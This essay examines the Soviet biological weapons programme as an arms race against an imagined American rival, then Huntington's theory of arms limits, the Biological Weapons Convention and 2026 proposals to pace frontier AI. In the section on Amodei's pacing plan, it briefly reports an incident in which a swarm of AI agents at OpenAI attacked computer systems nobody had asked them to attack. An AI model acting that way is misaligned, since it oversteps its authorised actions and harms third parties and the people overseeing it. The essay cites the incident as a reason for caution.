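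### From typhus to genetic engineering

The programme began in 1928, when a military council secretly ordered work on both biological weapons and defences against them. Leitenberg points out that at the time no other country had such a programme, and neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy. Soviet leaders knew, however, what disease could do to an army. Typhus had infected 20 to 30 million people in Soviet territory between 1918 and 1922 and killed about a tenth of them.

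Foreign examples influenced the Soviet programme more after the Second World War. In 1945 Soviet troops in Manchuria captured staff of Japan's biological weapons unit, and Soviet officials soon learned of the joint American, British and Canadian programme. In August 1967 a top-secret Soviet decree reviewed the evidence of a large American effort and called for Soviet preparations to match it.

By then the Soviet programme was stagnating. Under Stalin and Khrushchev, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded the state to suppress genetics, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology. Most senior defence officials thought nuclear weapons far superior to biological ones. Igor Domaradskij, who worked in the programme, later claimed that the military command had considered closing it.

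Instead, the Soviet leadership expanded its biological weapons programme. The new programme was to use genetic engineering, which Western laboratories were just inventing, to make microbes better suited to war than those found in nature. It was therefore an attempt at a qualitative advance. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* notes that the programme was under way before biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss genetic engineering.

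The Ministry of Defence kept its own institutes, and the ministries of health and agriculture ran others. The main addition was Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian biotechnology organisation that reported secretly to the military. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, dates its creation to 1973 and 1974 and estimates that it employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with another 15,000 at the Ministry of Defence. Davis counts 52 Biopreparat sites, some of them only workshops, garages or cover operations, while Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 working facilities in the whole programme. Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years, which Davis considers modest compared with spending on nuclear weapons.

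The programme was more secret than the nuclear one, because the treaty was about to make it illegal. Zilinskas thinks that even on the General Staff, the military's central planning body, only a few people knew of the plan to expand it. American researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners in the early 1990s, and the word "biological" never appears in the two volumes of results.

Western governments learned the truth about the programme only after the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that there had been an offensive programme and promised to abolish it, but he let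 the officers who had run it keep their posts.

### Whether it was a race

Under Huntington's definition, an arms race needs two states that are both increasing their arms in competition. The period from 1945 to 1969 comes closest to meeting it, because the 1967 decree shows that Soviet leaders measured their effort against the American one. There is less evidence that the Americans did the same. The 2012 history, as quoted by FAS, calls American intelligence on Soviet biological work before 1972 "relatively thin", so the American government could hardly have tried to match the Soviet programme.

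After 1969 only the Soviet Union was building biological weapons, so the definition of a race no longer fits. But a government that thinks its rival is still working in secret has the same reason to hurry as one in a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the Soviet programme as a race in this sense. They write that Soviet biologists, like the Manhattan Project's scientists, said they had put performance before safety because they feared a rival would catch up. They cite only Ord's work on the atomic bomb, which is weak support for a claim about biologists. Better evidence comes from what Soviet officials heard and said about the United States.

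### Belief in a hidden American programme

All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked about this had been required to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of them saw this as a crude appeal to patriotism. Davis writes that the Soviet Union did not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to give up their weapons, and regarded the convention as worthless.

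Nixon's announcement did not convince people who already distrusted him. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* notes that he made it under growing pressure over the American use of tear gas and Agent Orange in Vietnam, so a sceptic could see it as a public relations exercise. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories, and complained of the "superficiality" of his visit. Soviet officials came to believe that the Americans had closed their military laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies.

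American publications seemed to support this theory. In 1970 a US Army journal led with an article speculating about future biological weapons. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas suspects that Soviet officers read the American one the same way. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States had been working on "genetic weapons" for a long time, citing American defence budget documents from 1963 and 1970.

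The Americans had also kept their defensive research, which is hard to tell apart from work on weapons. Malet and Rogers (2012), in *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas*, describe this as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. A laboratory needs dangerous microbes to develop a vaccine against them, so a rival that sees the microbes cannot be sure what they are for. Malet and Rogers argue that each superpower had to presume the other would exploit any new technique.

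This evidence shows that many people in the programme were told of an American threat and that some believed in it, but not that this belief caused the expansion. Most of the scientists interviewed had worked for Biopreparat, which did not exist until after the leadership had made its decision. Some of those who spread the story of an American threat may not have believed it. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the Americans had stopped, since they saw the raw reports. Soviet military intelligence also tended to exaggerate American strength, which helped generals get money for the projects they favoured.

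### The American deception

The United States had encouraged the story. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they also used a double agent to tell it that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish". The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year.

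| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | Nixon ends the offensive programme | The existing programme is stagnating |
| 1970 to mid-1971 | A double agent passes on false reports of a hidden programme | A leading biochemist urges the party leadership to apply genetic engineering to weapons |
| End of 1971 | The destruction of stockpiles is under way | The leadership approves the expansion |
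| April 1972 | Signs the convention | Signs the convention |
| 1973–74 | No offensive programme | The leadership sets up Biopreparat |

The two historians' work differs on how much harm the deception did. Their 2012 book calls it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger passage, saying that the false belief in an American programme may have led to a "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. But after interviewing former officials and senior scientists, Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention.

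Both judgements could be right, because false reports might have enlarged one part of the programme without causing the whole. Leitenberg also found no mention of the deception in Central Committee documents, but this is weak evidence against its influence because those documents date from 1986 to 1992, at least 14 years after the decision. The operation stopped before the leadership acted, but that is also weak evidence, because nobody had told the Soviet Union that the earlier reports were false, and they were still recent when it approved the expansion. The best argument against giving the deception a large role is that Soviet scientists and generals had their own reasons for wanting the programme.

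### A weapon as a way to pay for science

Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist in the table, became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and soon afterwards became one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. He knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind, and he seems to have decided that the quickest way to get money for it was to stress its military uses. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector from the programme, said that Ovchinnikov sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum stressing those uses in 1970 or early 1971, modelled on a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum himself, but friends at the Academy had told him about it.

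According to a possibly apocryphal story, Ovchinnikov said that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Nearly all the former weapons scientists agreed that he had done the most to win political backing. Several said that he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and control over research money. The money also reached civilian science. In 1974 a second decree promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

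He also needed an ally in the armed forces, because Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most military decisions to them. General Yefim Smirnov had directed the military side of the programme since the 1950s and had to defend it against officers who thought it useless. Smirnov could cite the promise of genetic engineering to critics who complained that the old programme had produced little, and the supposed American programme to those who saw no need for a new one.

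Other explanations have less to do with the United States. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and many of the scientists interviewed thought that China was the intended target. Leitenberg found that the weapons could not have reached the American mainland outside Alaska, which is odd for a programme aimed mainly at the United States. Zilinskas suggests that Brezhnev may have wanted a large military project to reassure opponents of better relations with the West. The leadership could also expect not to be caught, because the convention had no inspections.

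Scientific ambition best explains why a programme that the military had thought of closing grew so fast just as genetic engineering appeared. But this account comes from scientists, who could see their own leaders lobbying but not what the generals discussed. Ovchinnikov also needed the American threat, because he could not have sold a weapons programme without an enemy. Even if few people at the top believed in the hidden American laboratories, the idea of them helped to win the argument.

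### Racing against an imagined opponent

A government that suspects a rival of cheating learns little from watching the rival close its laboratories, because a cheat would close them too. Suppose a Soviet official in 1972 thought there was a 60 percent chance that the Americans had a hidden programme. The Americans would have destroyed their known stockpile in front of the press whether or not they had one, so the official's estimate should have stayed at 60 percent.

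Leitenberg reports that Soviet intelligence never found a hidden programme between 1971 and 1992. If Soviet spies had a 20 percent chance each year of finding one that existed, one year without a discovery would lower the official's estimate that it existed from 60 to about 55 percent. Five years would lower it to 33 percent, and twenty years to under 2 percent. Officials should therefore have lost confidence in the theory, unless they thought their spies had almost no chance of success.

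The theory probably lasted because few people could test it. Soviet secrecy kept the raw intelligence from most of those who heard the briefings, and those who saw it had little to gain by arguing that the threat was imaginary. The theory may also have seemed plausible because Soviet officials were hiding weapons research in civilian institutes and could easily imagine the Americans doing the same.

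A race against an imagined rival is also harder to calm than a race against a real one. In the basic model, caution on one side encourages caution on the other. The United States went further and left the race altogether, but this could not encourage caution in people who did not believe it had left.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

The programme killed Soviet citizens in peacetime. In the late 1930s a researcher infected himself with plague during an experiment, travelled to Moscow before he had symptoms, and infected two other people. All three died, and the authorities moved his institute to an island.

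A much worse accident happened in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Zilinskas reports that an accident at a military production plant released a large number of anthrax spores, which the wind carried over parts of the city and then to six villages beyond it. At least 68 people died, according to Bangor Daily News. (Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly date the outbreak to 1982 and put the toll at over 100.)

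Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated in the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their 1994 study showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. A cloud of spores could explain this pattern more easily than contaminated meat.

Sverdlovsk is the clearest case of a biological weapons programme harming people who had no part in it, and the spores would have been just as deadly if the United States had been far ahead. The accident is weaker evidence that racing makes people careless, because Zilinskas does not report that managers were cutting corners to save time. The plant's main job was also to produce known agents in bulk, so the accident came from the quantitative side of the programme rather than from its attempts to invent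 something new.

The programme also continued after the deaths. The government closed the plant and moved its production to Kazakhstan. Davis recalls that in 1979 a senior British official still described the threat of biological weapons as "nebulous".

### The influenza of 1977

The influenza epidemic of 1977–78 spread much further than the anthrax, but its connection with weapons is doubtful. The virus was almost identical to strains that had circulated more than two decades earlier. Influenza viruses normally change quickly as they pass between people, so this one had probably been kept in a freezer since then.

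Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Rozo and Gronvall for a laboratory origin, but Rozo and Gronvall were more cautious about how the virus got out. They agreed that it probably did not come from nature and compared three explanations: a laboratory accident, a live-vaccine trial that went wrong, and deliberate release as a weapon. They concluded that more evidence was needed to settle the question, and that there were very plausible alternatives to a laboratory accident.

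If a vaccine trial caused the epidemic, it was a public health mistake and not the result of an arms race. A laboratory accident may also have had nothing to do with weapons, because civilian researchers keep old influenza strains too. The epidemic is good evidence that people can restart the spread of a virus that has died out, but not that competition between states led them to do it.

### Whether a new race is likely

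In April 2025 the US government reported that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. It also assessed that Iran still intended to research and develop such weapons, and said that some of China's activities raised concerns. Russia now denies that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, and three of its military laboratories have never opened to foreign inspectors. In 2012 Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those that countries would develop in the more distant future, and his defence minister promised to carry out the tasks Putin had set.

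Cross and Carus cite the American findings in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* but still consider a race unlikely. The number of offensive programmes peaked in the late 1970s, just after the convention took effect, and has since fallen to what they call an all-time low. They reject as technological determinism the idea that advances in biology will push states into building weapons. The Soviet case supports them on this point. In the 1970s the Soviet Union expanded its programme although it was far behind in genetic engineering, while the United States, which led the world in the field, had given up biological weapons.

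The Soviet case also weakens Cross and Carus's argument that states will show restraint mainly because biological weapons have so little military use. Many Soviet officers held that view of the weapons in the late 1960s, and a forecaster who knew this would have expected the programme to shrink. Instead, it grew enormously within a few years, because a few well-placed people wanted it and could point to a foreign threat. The low count of programmes is also less reassuring than it looks, since Cross and Carus note that American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme towards the end of the Cold War.

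Cross and Carus, writing in 2025, describe AI's effect on the threat of biological weapons, particularly from people with little or moderate skill, as "untested and unproven". Researchers had by then relied mostly on expert panels, workshops and questions put to the models, and Cross and Carus knew of no public test of AI's advice in practical work. Anthropic has since described a laboratory trial with inconclusive results. But such studies mainly test whether AI can help a novice, and a state can already hire trained biologists. A researcher they quote adds that AI does not remove a weapons programme's need to test its work in the physical world.

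Whether AI would make the weapon worth having matters more to a state. Nothing in this evidence suggests that AI would stop a disease from spreading back to the attacker or make a secret weapon a better deterrent. AI could make an attack less useful by speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. No one has measured how these effects influence governments' decisions.

AI might do more to change what governments suspect. The Soviet Union needed tens of thousands of people for its programme. If AI allowed a small team to do similar work, spies would be less likely to find it, and their failure to find anything would be less reassuring. In the earlier example, the official's estimate fell from 60 percent to under 2 percent after twenty years of failed searches. If the spies' chance of finding a programme had been 2 percent a year instead of 20, the estimate would have fallen only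 to 50 percent.

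## Limiting numbers and limiting inventions

Huntington thought arms agreements worked better when they limited the number of weapons each side owned than when they limited what either side could invent. A government decides how many ships it builds, but it has much less control over what scientists discover. He counted an agreement as successful if it lasted at least five years, and found that successful agreements generally limited numbers.

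He also expected rivals to compete in whatever way a limit still allowed. If they could not build more ships, they would try to build better ones, and a ban on a new weapon would lead them to build more of the old ones. He thought races in numbers were more likely to end in war, so he warned that a ban on building and testing long-range missiles "might well be disastrous" if it led the superpowers to build more aircraft and bases.

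### Battleships at Washington

One of his main examples was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. With a few exceptions, the five navies also agreed not to start building any more of these ships for ten years. Cheating was difficult because battleships take years to build and foreigners can watch the dockyards.

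Huntington gave several reasons for the treaty's success. It covered only one type of ship, so each government could see how it would affect the balance of power. It also belonged to a wider settlement that ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance and calmed disputes over China. Finally, many people, particularly in the United States, already thought battleships were past their peak. Governments found it easiest to limit a weapon that was losing its importance. Huntington explained the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 in the same way, since air power by then mattered more between the two countries. That agreement lasted less than four years, so it fails his test of success.

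As he would have predicted, Britain and the United States shifted their competition to cruisers, until the London treaty of 1930 limited those too. Navies also improved their aircraft carriers, which later did more than battleships to decide the Pacific war. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

The treaty also limited the quality of battleships. It capped each one at 35,000 tons and its guns at a 16-inch calibre, which ruled out larger designs that several navies had planned. These limits lasted as long as the limits on numbers.

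A later agreement shows that shifting competition from numbers to invention can be dangerous. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers but did not limit warheads. Both kept fitting several warheads to each missile, which made it more tempting to strike first.

The editor of the 1987 reprint agreed with Huntington that governments cannot do much to restrict scientific advances. He cited the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who compared the leader in an arms race to a skier breaking a trail for the one behind. But the editor questioned Huntington's assumption that the alternative to a race in invention was limited war, and suggested that an agreement to limit the race might be better than either. Jeremy Stone added that a quarter of the finished races on Huntington's list had ended in arms control. He thought an unnecessary race was dangerous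 in itself because it kept hostility alive and made small conflicts more likely to grow. These are good objections to Huntington's preference for racing, but they do not show how anyone could enforce a ban on invention.

### A ban with nothing to count

The Biological Weapons Convention attempts such a ban. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities" that peaceful or protective work cannot justify. They also give up the equipment for using microbes or toxins as weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons in war. Because the convention defines a weapon by its purpose, it covers microbes that nobody has made yet. It does not ban research, which countries need for vaccines and treatments.

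The same definition makes the convention hard to enforce. A tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and no one can tell from a small stock of anthrax what its owner intends. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The United States did not insist on them, since it had already decided that the weapons were of little use. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, as Russia does now.

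Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the system would miss cheats while exposing defence and commercial secrets. In December 2022 the members set up a working group to consider verification again, among other subjects. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. As of 2026 the convention still has no inspectors, and its next full review is due by 2027.

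Most countries have kept to the ban, but this is weak evidence that the ban restrains them. Few countries had wanted biological weapons before it, and the number of programmes peaked just after it took effect. The convention may have helped by making the weapons less useful, since violators have to keep them secret and a secret weapon deters nobody. The Soviet violation is stronger evidence of the convention's limits. The convention did not stop a government that wanted the weapons, and it gave that government no way to confirm that the Americans had stopped.

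The countries that gave up biological weapons did not replace them by building more weapons of an older kind, so the race in numbers that Huntington feared from a ban on invention did not happen. Battleships were easy to limit mainly because they were easy to see, so his claim that governments control numbers better than discoveries applies less well to biological weapons. Soviet officials hid anthrax factories as well as genetic research, and a biological programme may keep no stockpile to count.

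### What the 2026 proposals would limit

Several people and companies proposed ways to restrain AI development in 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist among the signatories. The letter would not itself slow anyone down, and a statement from OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among developers that a slowdown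 might be necessary but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that the slowdown should start now. He had two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents in an incident at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
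2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. It will be hard to define where full self-improvement begins, because AI already does part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude writes a significant proportion of the company's code.

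US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stricter limits in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, the magazine Reason reported in November 2026. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected that the bill would make today's AI illegal. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

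On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an independent auditor and puts a committee of its board in charge of oversight.

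The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Under the text printed in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company whose controls were too weak could therefore pass if they worked as designed. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because it does not limit speed.

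On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which is closely related to the pretraining loss the company had just published.

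Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He offered to work with OpenAI but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward after it has learned to predict text. The limit could move the competition from one kind of training to another, much as the Washington treaty moved naval competition from battleships to cruisers.

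| Proposal | What it would limit | Part of the race it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter (July) | Nothing yet, but it seeks tools for a later limit | Every competitor's speed, if governments use the tools |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Safety practice | Information |
| Amodei's coordinated pacing | Rate of progress in capability | Every participant's speed |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Capability | The prize and speed, within the United States |
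| White House accord | Safety practice | Information, if rivals learn what auditors find |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Capability, perhaps measured by perplexity | Every participant's speed |

None of these proposals directly targets decisiveness, but Altman and Brockman's limits might reduce it. A company that reached a limit a month early would gain little if it had to wait there. If it could pass the limit as soon as it had shown adequate safeguards, companies would compete to show them first. They would then have a commercial reason to invest in safety, but also a reason to press evaluators for quick approval.

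### Counting chips

Computing power is the closest thing in AI to a battleship, yet none of these plans centres on limiting it. Few companies make advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a site has, but they cannot easily see what its owner uses it for.

A limit on computing power would have to be strict to slow development much. In Gan's model, if all three laboratories cut the share of computing power they use for research from half to a quarter, the takeoff would take 22 months instead of 18. The effect is small because halving the computing power used for research slows it by only about 30 percent, and the laboratories' total computing power keeps growing.

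A building holiday like the one agreed at Washington would slow the takeoff more. If total computing power stopped growing at the start of the takeoff and laboratories still spent half of it on research, Gan's equations would give a takeoff of about 32 months. If laboratories also halved the research share, the equations would give about 45 months.

A limit on chips would also encourage companies to find methods that get more out of each chip. This shift from numbers to invention, which Huntington would have welcomed, is a drawback for AI because inventions make the models more dangerous and outsiders cannot count inventions.

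A limit on capability avoids this problem because it applies however a company makes progress, but it depends on good tests and quick decisions. In Gan's model, laboratories going at full speed take 15 months to get through the first half of the takeoff and only three months to get through the second, when three-quarters of the danger occurs. Regulators who waited for clear evidence of danger might have only weeks to act.

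### Cheats, foreign rivals and incumbents

The most common objection to pacing is that nobody could verify it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the race cannot slow down and describes Anthropic's ideas as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Anthropic had itself concluded that a meaningful slowdown would need agreement among several well-funded laboratories in different countries. Amodei had once similarly argued that authoritarian countries would keep going because no one could enforce an agreement.

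Amodei's main answer is embedded evaluators, whom he compares to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. They would address the problem of hidden progress that Fudenberg and Koh identified, but only in companies that let them in. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. No comparable arrangement exists for checking a Chinese laboratory, so verification remains the weakest part of any global agreement.

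China's progress also limits how much time the United States could gain by slowing down alone. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety research. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, so if American companies alone slowed down for a year or two, they could lose their entire lead. Amodei therefore wants to seek an agreement with China while keeping the export controls that restrict its access to advanced chips.

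The Chinese government may see such an offer as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Huntington found that the stronger side in a race often proposes a freeze. Between 1905 and 1912, Britain repeatedly offered Germany a naval agreement, and the Germans took the offers as an effort to stop the competition "at the moment of its own greatest preponderance". Huntington thought a state that gives up more of its goal must receive something in return. For China, the obvious compensation would be better access to chips, which Amodei wants to withhold.

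Critics at home suspect a similar motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh cite others who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent companies and their profits.

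Whether pacing protects incumbents depends on the rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader eventually waits while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. Expensive audits, by contrast, protect incumbents, because large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. Protecting incumbents might make the race safer, since more competitors bring more danger in most of the models. But customers would face higher prices and fewer choices, so a government should not let the leading companies write the rule.

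### Sharing the prize and paying for harm

Governments could also leave speed alone and change what competitors stand to gain or lose. One way is to make the winner share the prize. Suppose the winner of the basic model's race must give the loser an amount t if all goes well. Winning safely is then worth 1 − t, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − η + t. For two equal rivals who know each other's capability, the safety level becomes

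s = 2(1 − t)/[m(η − 2t)], or 1 if that is greater than 1

When enmity (η) is 0.9 and decisiveness (m) is 5, sharing a quarter of the prize lowers the risk of disaster from 56% to 25%. In Gan's model, the three laboratories require a cut in hazard of 8.3% for each month of delay. Dividing half the commercial prize equally among them would lower that requirement to 4.5%, still far above the 0.25% required under a common rule.

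Companies could make a promise to share the prize binding, because a government can tax the winner or enforce a contract. States have no such authority above them, and a state that gained power over all the others through AI could break its promise as soon as it won. Sharing therefore works better when the prize is money or medicine than when the loser fears for its security. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids part of this problem by offering states civilian nuclear technology while they abstain from nuclear weapons, instead of promising to share it once a race is over.

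The other way is liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes. If the competitor responsible for a disaster must pay a penalty L, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, the safety level of equal rivals becomes

s = [L + 2(1 + L)/m]/(η + L), or 1 if that is greater than 1

At the same levels of enmity and decisiveness, a penalty equal to half the value of a safe win lowers the risk from 56% to 21%. Like the deposit Tan suggests, the penalty applies only to the competitor that deploys the technology.

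The formula assumes that the developer can pay and that a court can make it pay. This is reasonable for a harm such as a hacked hospital, but no company could pay for the largest disasters. Requiring insurance would increase the amount available, but insurers can also go bankrupt. A national court also has little power over a foreign laboratory, and almost none over a foreign government's weapons programme.
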